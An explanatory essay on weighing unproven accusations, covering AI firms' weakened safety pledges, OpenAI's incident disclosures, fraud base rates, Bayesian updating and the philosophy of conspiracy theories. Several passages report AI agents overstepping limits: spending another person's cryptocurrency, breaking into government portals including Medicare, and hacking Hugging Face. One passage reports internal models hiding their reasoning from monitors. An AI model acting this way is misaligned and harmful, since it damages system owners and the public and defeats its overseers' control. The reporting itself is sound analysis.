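No court had tested these allegations when the states filed them, and the attorneys general are elected officials with their own interest in being believed. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so it may eventually produce evidence that neither side's press statements contain. It can also threaten much larger losses than SB 53 does, which gives a company good reason to check its advertising. The states' suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

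### The record of AI companies' promises

Broken promises are harder to punish than false statements of fact, so a company's record of keeping its promises matters more. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

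The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The scores measure what the companies could demonstrate from public documents, which may differ from what they did. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, but some of them may guard their weights well and keep the details from potential thieves. Other scores were too generous, since companies that made no images or audio could get full marks for labelling them as AI-generated. Still, anyone who took the original announcement as proof of good conduct was relying on promises that were, on average, only about half documented.

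A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave none an overall grade above C+. Seven outside reviewers worked from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

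Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute also admits it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful. Both problems affect the grades more than they affect the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published pledge.

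*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) made that comparison for whole safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across 12 revisions by seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so a framework could grow longer while its older commitments weakened.

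Zhu then tested whether someone could learn what had changed in a revision by reading only the company's own account of it. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies failed to identify 64% of the significant changes. They missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. On a more lenient test, which gave companies credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment affected, they missed 30% of the significant changes. Before one revision, Google DeepMind defined a danger level partly by AI research speeding up "substantially", for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the example and the dates, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its danger levels.

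Zhu was the only person who judged which changes were significant. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the classification and carried out all the reliability checks. They often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which makes the 64% less certain than the 30%. The study also can't show why companies left changes out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that a company might even strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public text.

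Revisions also weaken SB 53, because a company that may be fined for breaking its framework can rewrite the framework first. The law requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that a justification explains why a company changed its framework without necessarily listing what it changed, and proposes requiring companies to list every significant change. This would take them little work and would be easy to check. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for its largest revision, and its account of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 significant changes.

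Competition explains some of the retreat. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* in the newsletter modelrepublic. Kaplan may well be right about the pressure. But a company is most likely to need a promise to pause when its rivals are close behind, so a promise that lapses under competition is worth little to the public.

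### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Admissions are the most believable kind of self-report, because few companies would invent embarrassing failures. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that OpenAI's agents did at least what the company has admitted. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases in which they did things nobody had authorised. In one, according to Forlini, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent someone else's money to finish a task. In another, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data.

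Outsiders cannot be sure that OpenAI's list of incidents is complete. The company finds the cases, describes them and decides which to label "critical". An industry analyst called the process "internal and voluntary", though also "a step in the right direction" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). On October 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incidents still to be disclosed were no more severe than those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The next four included two that the company labelled critical. That doesn't contradict Altman, since the public already knew about the break-in at Hugging Face, but outsiders could not check his claim when he made it.

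OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it refused to answer. The European Commission did receive a report about the wiki. Nolan explains that EU law requires AI developers to report serious incidents, while no US law required OpenAI to disclose this one. The contrast suggests legal duties make companies more forthcoming. But the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the story broke.

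Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a case that was especially serious for the Australian government, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. The company told the government on September 10, in an email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public.

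The warning therefore came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, which would excuse that part of the delay but not the other 29 days. Even if it was still establishing the facts during those 29 days, the agency running the portal had an open security hole and could have helped. The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, he said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

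OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Albanese similarly said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His statement adds evidence to OpenAI's only if government staff had examined the portal's logs themselves.

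### An agreement with no text

In November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

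The Chinese account is some evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, because the two governments have different interests and neither could dictate what the other said, but it doesn't confirm the military part. American officials had a reason to announce a success whether the leaders had settled the terms or only agreed in principle, so Bessent's statement does little to show which happened.

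Without a text, nobody can say what the two sides promised. A human could be "involved" by approving every target or just by switching the system on. Either government could later adopt the looser reading and deny breaking its word. A signed text, or a Chinese statement specifically about military decisions, would be much better evidence that the agreement exists. To learn whether either army keeps to it, someone would have to see how its officers use AI.

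## When an unproven accusation deserves belief

Accusations against institutions usually reach the public before anyone has proved or disproved them. The institution then denies the charge or gives its own version of events, but a bare denial does little to show whether the charge is true. A reader can start with how common the alleged misconduct is, then adjust for what the accuser could know and stands to gain, how specific the charge is, and what supports it besides the accuser's word.

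### How common misconduct is

Past convictions are a poor guide to how many companies cheat because, as the economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught".

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, its other clients came under extra scrutiny. The paper compares these former clients with companies that had used other auditors, counting frauds that started before November 30, 2001, but came to light only afterwards. Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed 30 frauds per 1,000 former Andersen clients, while normal scrutiny exposed 10 per 1,000 other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, normal scrutiny would be catching at most one fraud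 in three.

Those numbers are invented, but the one-in-three rate is the researchers' actual finding. From it they estimated that about 10% of large publicly traded US firms commit securities fraud (deceiving investors) in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, normal detection works better than the estimate suggests. If the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds, normal detection works worse, which is why the researchers call their figure for undetected fraud a lower bound. *Fraud Power Laws* cites a range of 10% to 22% for the share of firms that misreport each year.

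The 10% figure covers every kind of securities fraud, so before any evidence comes in, the chance that a company committed the particular fraud it is accused of is lower. The figure also leaves out misconduct that doesn't deceive investors. Frontier AI companies are too few and too new to support a similar estimate of how often they break their safety rules.

A more direct base rate would be the share of similar accusations that investigators confirmed. Company hotlines and government agencies can calculate this for the reports they receive. But if investigators confirm 40 reports out of 100, some of the other 60 may be true but too vague to pursue or impossible to prove. A company that investigates itself may also be more willing to confirm complaints about junior staff than about directors. And if most reports to a hotline are about expenses and bullying, its confirmation rate is weak evidence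 of whether an anonymous post about AI safeguards is true.

### What the accuser knows and wants

Accusations from people with no official duty to look for wrongdoing deserve attention, because such people expose much of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In an early draft, they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 6% (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007). People with an explicit mandate to detect fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

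Employees are good sources because they can see what happens where they work. An engineer who ran an AI company's monitoring system knows whether it was switched off in August, but even an honest salesperson who heard about it at lunch can only repeat what the engineer said. "An insider" could describe either of them, so a reader should ask what this person's job would have let them see.

An accuser's motive also affects how much belief an accusation deserves. *Business Ethics (2010)* quotes a research finding that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". Someone who risks a career to make an accusation probably believes it. A competitor or a dismissed manager may have less to lose and something to gain. Their accusations may still be true, since people with a grudge also have a reason to search for real faults.

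An accuser who stands to gain money may still be honest. Under US law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The 2007 draft found that these rewards influenced the detection of fraud without increasing frivolous suits. This is probably because an accuser who loses the case gets no share. A motive is worrying when a false accusation would serve it as well as a true one, as when the accuser wants to damage a competitor in the week of its product launch.

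### From a rumour to a document

Suppose an anonymous post accuses a large listed company of inflating its sales. A reader starts from the 10% base rate, which is high for one particular kind of fraud, and judges such a post twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. A journalist then obtains and authenticates an internal document that supports the post. The reader judges this document ten times as likely to turn up if the accusation is true.

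| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:9 | 10% |
| Anonymous post | 2 | 2:9 | 18% |
| Authenticated document | 10 | 20:9 | 69% |

Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 2,000 companies, 200 are guilty and 1,800 are innocent. Someone posts accusations against 40 of the guilty companies and 180 of the innocent ones. Damaging documents then emerge about 20 of the accused guilty companies and 9 of the accused innocent ones, so 69% of the accused companies with damaging documents (20 of 29) are guilty. If the starting probability were 2% instead of 10%, the same post and document would raise it to only 29%.

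The post gets a low ratio because anyone could have written it. It would deserve a higher one if it named the customer, the invoice and the date, since the customer could then expose a lie. Details that nobody can check are less useful, because they make a story more vivid but each one is also another thing that might be wrong.

The document's ratio isn't enormous either, because its authenticity shows only that the company produced it. It could be a proposal that managers rejected, or one page of a longer report that explains the figures. How the accuser found it also matters, because someone who searches 100,000 emails for the worst sentence will probably find a bad one even at an honest company. If searching this way lowered the document's ratio from 10 to 2, the probability of guilt would be 31%.

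### When a second report adds nothing

On November 24, Mills reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) and TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) followed the same day. On November 25, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) reprinted passages of the Axios text. Someone who saw all four headlines might have thought there was a lot of evidence, but it all came from Mills's reporting.

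A copy of a story supports it only if outlets are more likely to copy true stories than false ones. Suppose they copy 60% of the true ones and 58% of the false ones, because a few editors call the company first. In the sales example, one copy of the anonymous post would raise the probability from 18% to just under 19%. A reader who mistook the post and three copies for four independent sources, each twice as likely to appear if the accusation were true as if it were false, would arrive at 64%.

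An official letter can repeat an accusation without adding evidence for it. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The letter cites press reports, including a Reuters story in which unnamed sources claimed that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation of that claim.

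Real confirmation comes from someone who reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, such as a second reporter with different sources. Accounts from two employees who read different logs are better evidence than accounts from ten who heard about the logs from one colleague.

### What an innocent institution could easily show

A factory falsely accused of skipping its annual fire inspection can usually produce the certificate. Suppose 80% of innocent factories would do so within a week, and no guilty factory could. A week without a certificate then multiplies the odds of guilt by five, so a starting probability of 10% rises to 36%.

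Withholding proof of innocence is much weaker evidence of guilt if revealing the proof would cause harm. A hospital accused of mistreating a patient might be able to clear itself only by publishing that patient's records. If 10% of innocent hospitals would do that, and no guilty one could, a failure to publish raises the probability of guilt from 10% to only 11%. An AI company with good reason to keep its test records private has less excuse for refusing to show them to an outsider who agrees to keep them secret.

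### OpenAI and its own safety rules

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, needed no inside source for the accusation it made against OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their own frameworks.

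OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

This reply makes part of the accusation easier to believe, because OpenAI defended the absence of the safeguards instead of saying that they were in place. The remaining dispute is about what the framework required and what the model could do. Anyone can read the framework, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading it that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode co-sponsored SB 53, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so Calvin knows the law well but also has an interest in seeing it enforced.

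OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, though it could have amended the framework beforehand. That looks bad, but a company that had always understood the rule this way might have seen no need to amend it.

The model's autonomy is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't prove the conclusion wrong.

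The public evidence therefore gives good support to the modest charge that OpenAI relied on a convenient reading of a rule it had written unclearly. Whether it broke the law depends on how a court would read the rule. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It would presumably have said the same whether or not it was investigating, so its answer supports neither side.

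### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic's enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern is a long series of repeats beside the gene for a known enzyme. The company said that nobody seemed to have noticed the repeats before and that it didn't yet know what the repeats and the enzyme do together.

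Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already made the finding credited to Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, says that the team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing and had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). But he did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had.

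It should be fairly easy to settle whether his team saw the pattern first, because the team could show dated drafts and data files to a biologist both sides trust, without publishing them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". That makes it more plausible that the Copenhagen team knew about this one, but it also means that such knowledge could be found outside the team.

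Mestre's worry that Claude learned about the pattern from his team is much harder to test. In an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published in the newspaper Sabah, he stressed that both groups had described the same genes in the same viruses. But if the repeats exist, two teams could find them independently. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence of copying. Mapmakers have caught copyists by drawing streets that don't exist.

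Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biologists had no access to them. This precise statement is more useful than a general assurance, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the training records. Mestre also told Anadolu that extensions had given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including his team's Google Drive and Slack messages. An auditor would want to know whether "user transcripts" includes files that Claude opened through them. Anthropic did not answer CNN's later request for comment, but it had less reason to respond because it had already given its position to the Times.

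His objection to the phrase "autonomous discovery" is better supported, partly by Anthropic's own statements. The company announced that its scientists' involvement was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". As Bot Mutiny notes, the accompanying technical report describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These statements alone are enough to conclude that people contributed more than the announcement suggested, even if Claude never learned anything from Copenhagen.

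The accusation became stronger as others repeated it. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) used the words "stolen scientific discovery" in its headline, and its introduction said Mestre had implied that Claude copied his research. Later in the article, Mestre said he couldn't reach a firm conclusion about whether his unpublished work led Claude to its result.

### The fears of unnamed employees

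Mills's report for Axios is the hardest of these accusations to check, because the public can't use the models or identify the sources. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that the newest models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

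Two dozen sources are good evidence that these fears exist, but poor evidence of how widespread they are. Both companies have large staffs, so a determined reporter could probably find two dozen worried people whether 5% or 50% of the staff were worried. An anonymous survey by an outside body would give a better estimate. Even a widely shared fear would not prove that the models are uncontrollable, since colleagues who read the same internal memo may all be making the same mistake.

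Some named people have said similar things in public. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Such statements add more than another anonymous source would, because readers know who made them and can hold that person to them. A Slashdot commenter suspected that the warnings were marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Marketing could explain some executives' warnings, but it explains less well why some employees want to halt training or told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

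Neither company's published reply denies that employees have these fears. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. A reader can be confident that people inside both companies are seriously concerned, and should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Someone would have to examine the test results to find out how bad the problem is.

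### What silence means when speaking is risky

Employees who criticise their company under their own names may lose their jobs. Former employees may have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. These risks help explain why people speak anonymously, and they also limit what outsiders can conclude from silence.

Suppose ten employees would know if a company had switched off its safeguards, and each, if free to talk, would independently have a 20% chance of speaking up. The chance that all ten stay quiet about a real breach is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If nobody would invent a breach, their silence should raise an outsider's confidence that the safeguards are still on from 50% to about 90%. If a non-disparagement clause cut each person's chance of speaking to 2%, all ten would stay quiet about a real breach 82% of the time, and their silence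 should raise that confidence only to about 55%.

Whistleblower protections have the opposite effect. SB 53 includes them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. If employees know about the protections and trust them, their silence is more reassuring. Each accusation may be slightly weaker evidence, because employees risk less by making it. This is usually worthwhile because outsiders hear about more real problems, and the finding on rewards for exposing fraud suggests that weak accusations won't necessarily become more common.

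David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson had unusually good access and put his name to the criticism, so he probably means it. But whether a culture is broken is a matter of judgement, and an outsider could check a claim about a specific safety report much more easily.

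A company that wants outsiders to treat its employees' silence as a good sign can publish the terms it asks departing staff to sign and release former staff from any ban on criticism. If it keeps such a ban, outsiders shouldn't give it much credit for a lack of complaints.

### Investigating, believing and accusing

A person who suspends judgement about an accusation can still estimate how likely it is to be true. After the anonymous post in the sales example, the reader thought there was an 18% chance of fraud. That isn't high enough to believe the accusation, but it is a reason to keep it in mind.

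An 18% chance of fraud may well be high enough to justify an investigation. If an audit has an 80% chance of finding a real fraud in time to save an investor $1 million, it is worth up to 0.18 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $144,000. Investigating the company doesn't treat it as guilty, and a fair investigation may clear it. Meanwhile, the investor can delay buying shares without deciding whether the company committed fraud.

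Once the document raises the probability to 69%, the reader can reasonably believe the accusation while remaining ready to drop it. Stating it publicly as a fact requires stronger evidence. A newspaper that did so in 100 cases with this much evidence would wrongly condemn about 31 companies, and many readers would never see the corrections. It could instead report who made the accusation and what the evidence is, though some readers will still assume the accusation is proven.

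Courts let people make formal accusations before they can prove them, and lawyers mark in the text which allegations the accuser knows firsthand. In its 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office claims "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", which means it thinks they are true and hopes to prove them.

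The same person can take different positions on different parts of one dispute. In the Copenhagen case, there is already enough evidence to believe that Anthropic's announcement understated the human contribution and to justify a confidential comparison of the two teams' records. The evidence doesn't show whether Claude learned anything from Mestre's work, and nobody has offered evidence that would justify publicly calling the discovery stolen.

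## Conspiracy theories and the burden of proof

If officials secretly arranged an event, they and everyone who helped them would presumably lie about it afterwards. An accuser can then treat their denials, and any other contrary evidence, as part of the deception. This makes the accusation harder to test than an accusation that a company inflated its sales. Many people dismiss accusations of secret plots as conspiracy theories. Philosophers disagree about whether we have good reason to doubt a claim because it is a conspiracy theory, partly because they define the term differently.

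### What counts as a conspiracy theory

In the neutral sense, a conspiracy theory explains an event by the secret joint action of several people. Historians explain the murder of Julius Caesar and the attacks of September 11, 2001 this way, so anyone who accepts their accounts believes some conspiracy theories. In everyday speech, the term is usually an insult. According to *Some Conspiracy Theories* (Dentith 2023), the philosophers M. Giulia Napolitano and Kevin Reuter ran five studies of how people use the term and concluded that it mainly expresses a negative judgement. They would keep it for flawed theories and call the others "conspiratorial explanations".

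Another philosopher, David Coady, defined a conspiracy theory as an account that conflicts with the official one. As Mittendorf (2023) notes in *Should We be Generalists about Official Stories?*, Coady didn't think this conflict made a theory irrational, since the official account is often just as conspiratorial as its rivals. Coady's definition and the neutral one classify some explanations differently.

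| Explanation | Conspiracy theory in the neutral sense? | Conspiracy theory in Coady's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda planned the September 11 attacks | Yes | No |
| The US government planned them | Yes | Yes |
| Nixon's White House covered up its part in Watergate, as people saw it in 1972 | Yes | Yes |
| The same explanation today | Yes | No |

Under Coady's definition, the Watergate explanation stopped being a conspiracy theory once officials accepted it. If every theory that proves right is reclassified this way, the remaining ones will have a poor record however good the original accusations were. The definition also excludes a government's own false theories. For example, the Bush administration tried to implicate Saddam Hussein in the September 11 attacks (Boudry, *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, 2022). *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) argues that critics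 concentrate on theories from outside the dominant institutions and neglect those from within them. It may also be unclear what the official account is, since people can fake official backing well enough to mislead experts (*Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries*, 2025). The neutral definition avoids these problems because it leaves open who proposed a theory and whether it is true.

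### Judging each theory or the whole class

Particularists think people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, as they would any other theory. Charles Pigden, M Dentith and Lee Basham hold this view, and Pigden calls the general suspicion of conspiracy theories a dangerous and idiotic superstition. Particularists worry that real conspirators benefit when the public rejects accusations without examining them. Dentith says the Nixon administration initially dismissed the Watergate accusations as conspiracy theories. Boudry points out that Dentith gives no quotations, but finds the claim plausible because calling the accusations conspiracy theories would have been clever of a conspirator.

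Generalists think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, though most now treat the bad reputation as a reason to doubt a theory at first, not to refuse to investigate it. Their arguments for this view are quite different.

Quassim Cassam based his case against conspiracy theories on the character of the people who believe them. He invented a man called Oliver, whose gullibility, cynicism and prejudice lead him to think the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Dentith replies that Cassam assumes Oliver's theory is baseless. Cassam later called intellectual character "a side issue" and treated conspiracy theories mainly as political propaganda. Dentith's reply succeeds, and it also works against the propaganda argument, because an accusation can be true even if gullible people repeat it or a political party exploits it.

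Keith Harris argues that most past conspiracy theories were false, so the next one probably is too. The weakness of this base-rate argument is that the rate depends on which theories one counts. The argument also works better against some theories about President Kennedy's assassination than others. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans thought that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone, but they disagreed about who was behind him. The Mafia and the federal government were each named by 13%, the CIA by 7% and Cuba by 5%. If each theory names a different sole culprit, at most one can be right, so each should be given a low initial probability. Their disagreement counts much less against the vaguer claim that Oswald had help.

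Boudry adds that anyone can produce a conspiracy theory about any event by rejecting the official account, looking for gaps in it, finding someone who benefited, and treating missing evidence as a sign of a careful cover-up. After every recent terrorist attack, people have claimed within hours or even minutes that a government staged it. Suppose such claims follow 99% of the events that had a hidden conspiracy behind them and 95% of those that didn't. Hearing one should then raise the estimated probability of a conspiracy from 5% to only about 5.2%. Particularists have no good reply to this argument, but they hardly need one, because it concerns only the existence of a rumour. A document or a witness would still have to be judged separately.

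### Keeley's argument about ever-wider distrust

In 1999, Brian Keeley made what is probably the best general argument against a large group of conspiracy theories. As such a theory grows to explain away contrary evidence, its believer has to distrust more and more people, leaving fewer to trust about anything. For example, someone might suspect that Oswald killed Kennedy on another person's orders, a plot that would need only two or three people. But the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that Oswald acted alone, so the believer has to suppose that its members joined the cover-up or chose to ignore evidence. Journalists and historians have since investigated the assassination too, and the believer needs a reason to distrust them as well.

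Keeley's argument depends on how independent the people who would have to go along with a cover-up are from one another. If four independent bodies each have a 10% chance of going along with it, the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000. If one minister controls all four, it may be close to 10%. The argument is strong where rival newspapers, courts and universities can contradict the government, and weak in a dictatorship. Boudry accepts this limit and adds that it is reasonable to consider a conspiracy soon after an event, even without direct evidence, because nobody has looked properly yet. Investigators who had refused to do so would have missed Watergate. Boudry would reject a theory only when its supporters have to make the conspirators impossibly clever and powerful to save it.

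Basham answers that competent conspirators would leave no evidence, so we learn nothing from failing to find any and should stay neutral. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, replies that being unable to rule something out doesn't make it as likely as not. People are indiscreet and incompetent, and some of them gain by changing sides. That seems right. Noordhof is less convincing when he says that even competent conspiracies eventually come to light, since we wouldn't know about any that hadn't. Basham's answer shows that a perfect secret is possible, but not that a vast one is at all likely.

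### Positions between the two camps

Patrick Stokes has described his view as "reluctant particularism" or "defeasible generalism". He is mainly concerned with the harm of accusing innocent people, such as the bereaved parents whom conspiracy theorists call actors after a school shooting. Boudry shares this concern but objects that reluctance to accuse can also protect the guilty. Stokes's argument is a good reason to be careful about what one says in public, but it does not help determine how probable a theory is.

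Noordhof objects to only some conspiracy theories. He thinks it is wrong, unless other considerations outweigh this, to believe one that contradicts a well-supported official account or the view of most independent experts. He is equally suspicious of theories whose supporters adjust them to fit every contrary finding but never look for anything new that the adjusted version would predict. His third warning sign is reliance on guesses about strangers' motives, because some set of motives will fit almost any behaviour. A theory with these features may still be true, and strong evidence can outweigh them.

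Dentith can accept most of this, since they treat the generalists' criticisms as useful guidelines for assessing particular theories and deny only that the criticisms apply to all of them. Dentith and Noordhof still differ on whether a warning sign is enough to withhold belief before anyone investigates. Noordhof's answer is more practical for ordinary readers, who will never investigate most of what they hear.

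Much of the remaining dispute is about what "conspiracy theory" means. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, say that the dispute as it stands is "merely verbal" because each side is right about what it calls a conspiracy theory. They try to revive it by analysing the ordinary concept, and propose that conspiracy theories are theories undermined by the testimony of people in a better position to know. On that definition generalism is true, but finding out whether better-informed people contradict a given theory still requires examining the case. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) would drop the division between generalists and particularists because it conflates two debates.

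### Official accounts as evidence

An official account is evidence too, but its strength varies widely. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks official status is no sign of truth when an account comes from political authorities, but that people should defer to accounts from experts. Tim Hayward objects that political or economic interests can capture experts, and that citizens sometimes investigate as rigorously as officials do. He also thinks that declaring something "the official story" is an attempt to end the debate that gives experts their authority. Mittendorf concludes that this doesn't make every official story suspect. Calling an account official doesn't show whether it is true, and scientists can have excellent reasons for treating a question such as evolution as settled.

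How much weight an official account deserves depends largely on how officials reached it. Suppose an agency chooses the members of an inquiry and the papers they see, and inquiries of this kind clear 95% of innocent agencies and 80% of guilty ones. A finding of innocence should then raise a reader's confidence that the agency is innocent from 50% to about 54%. If an independent inquiry with full access also clears 95% of innocent agencies but only 20% of guilty ones, the same finding should raise that confidence from 50% to about 83%.

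Doubting an official account is different from accepting a particular alternative. A reader who distrusts the government's explanation of a plane crash has some reason to think something else caused it, but that might be a mechanical fault, a pilot's mistake or a missile. Noordhof notes that anyone who blames a missile has to establish their own credibility.

### How long a large group can keep a secret

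Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on Keeley's intuition that huge conspiracies are hard to hide. Suppose N people share a secret, and each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak in a year, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of exposure. Over t years:

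chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after penicillin could have cured them. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic work at the FBI about six years after the bureau learned of it.

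Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. With 30,000 people involved in PRISM, 6,700 in Tuskegee and 500 at the FBI, this gave a p of about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. He used the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators. For smaller groups, this choice greatly changes the estimated chance of exposure within 25 years.

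| People who share the secret | p = 4 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.97% | over 99.9% |

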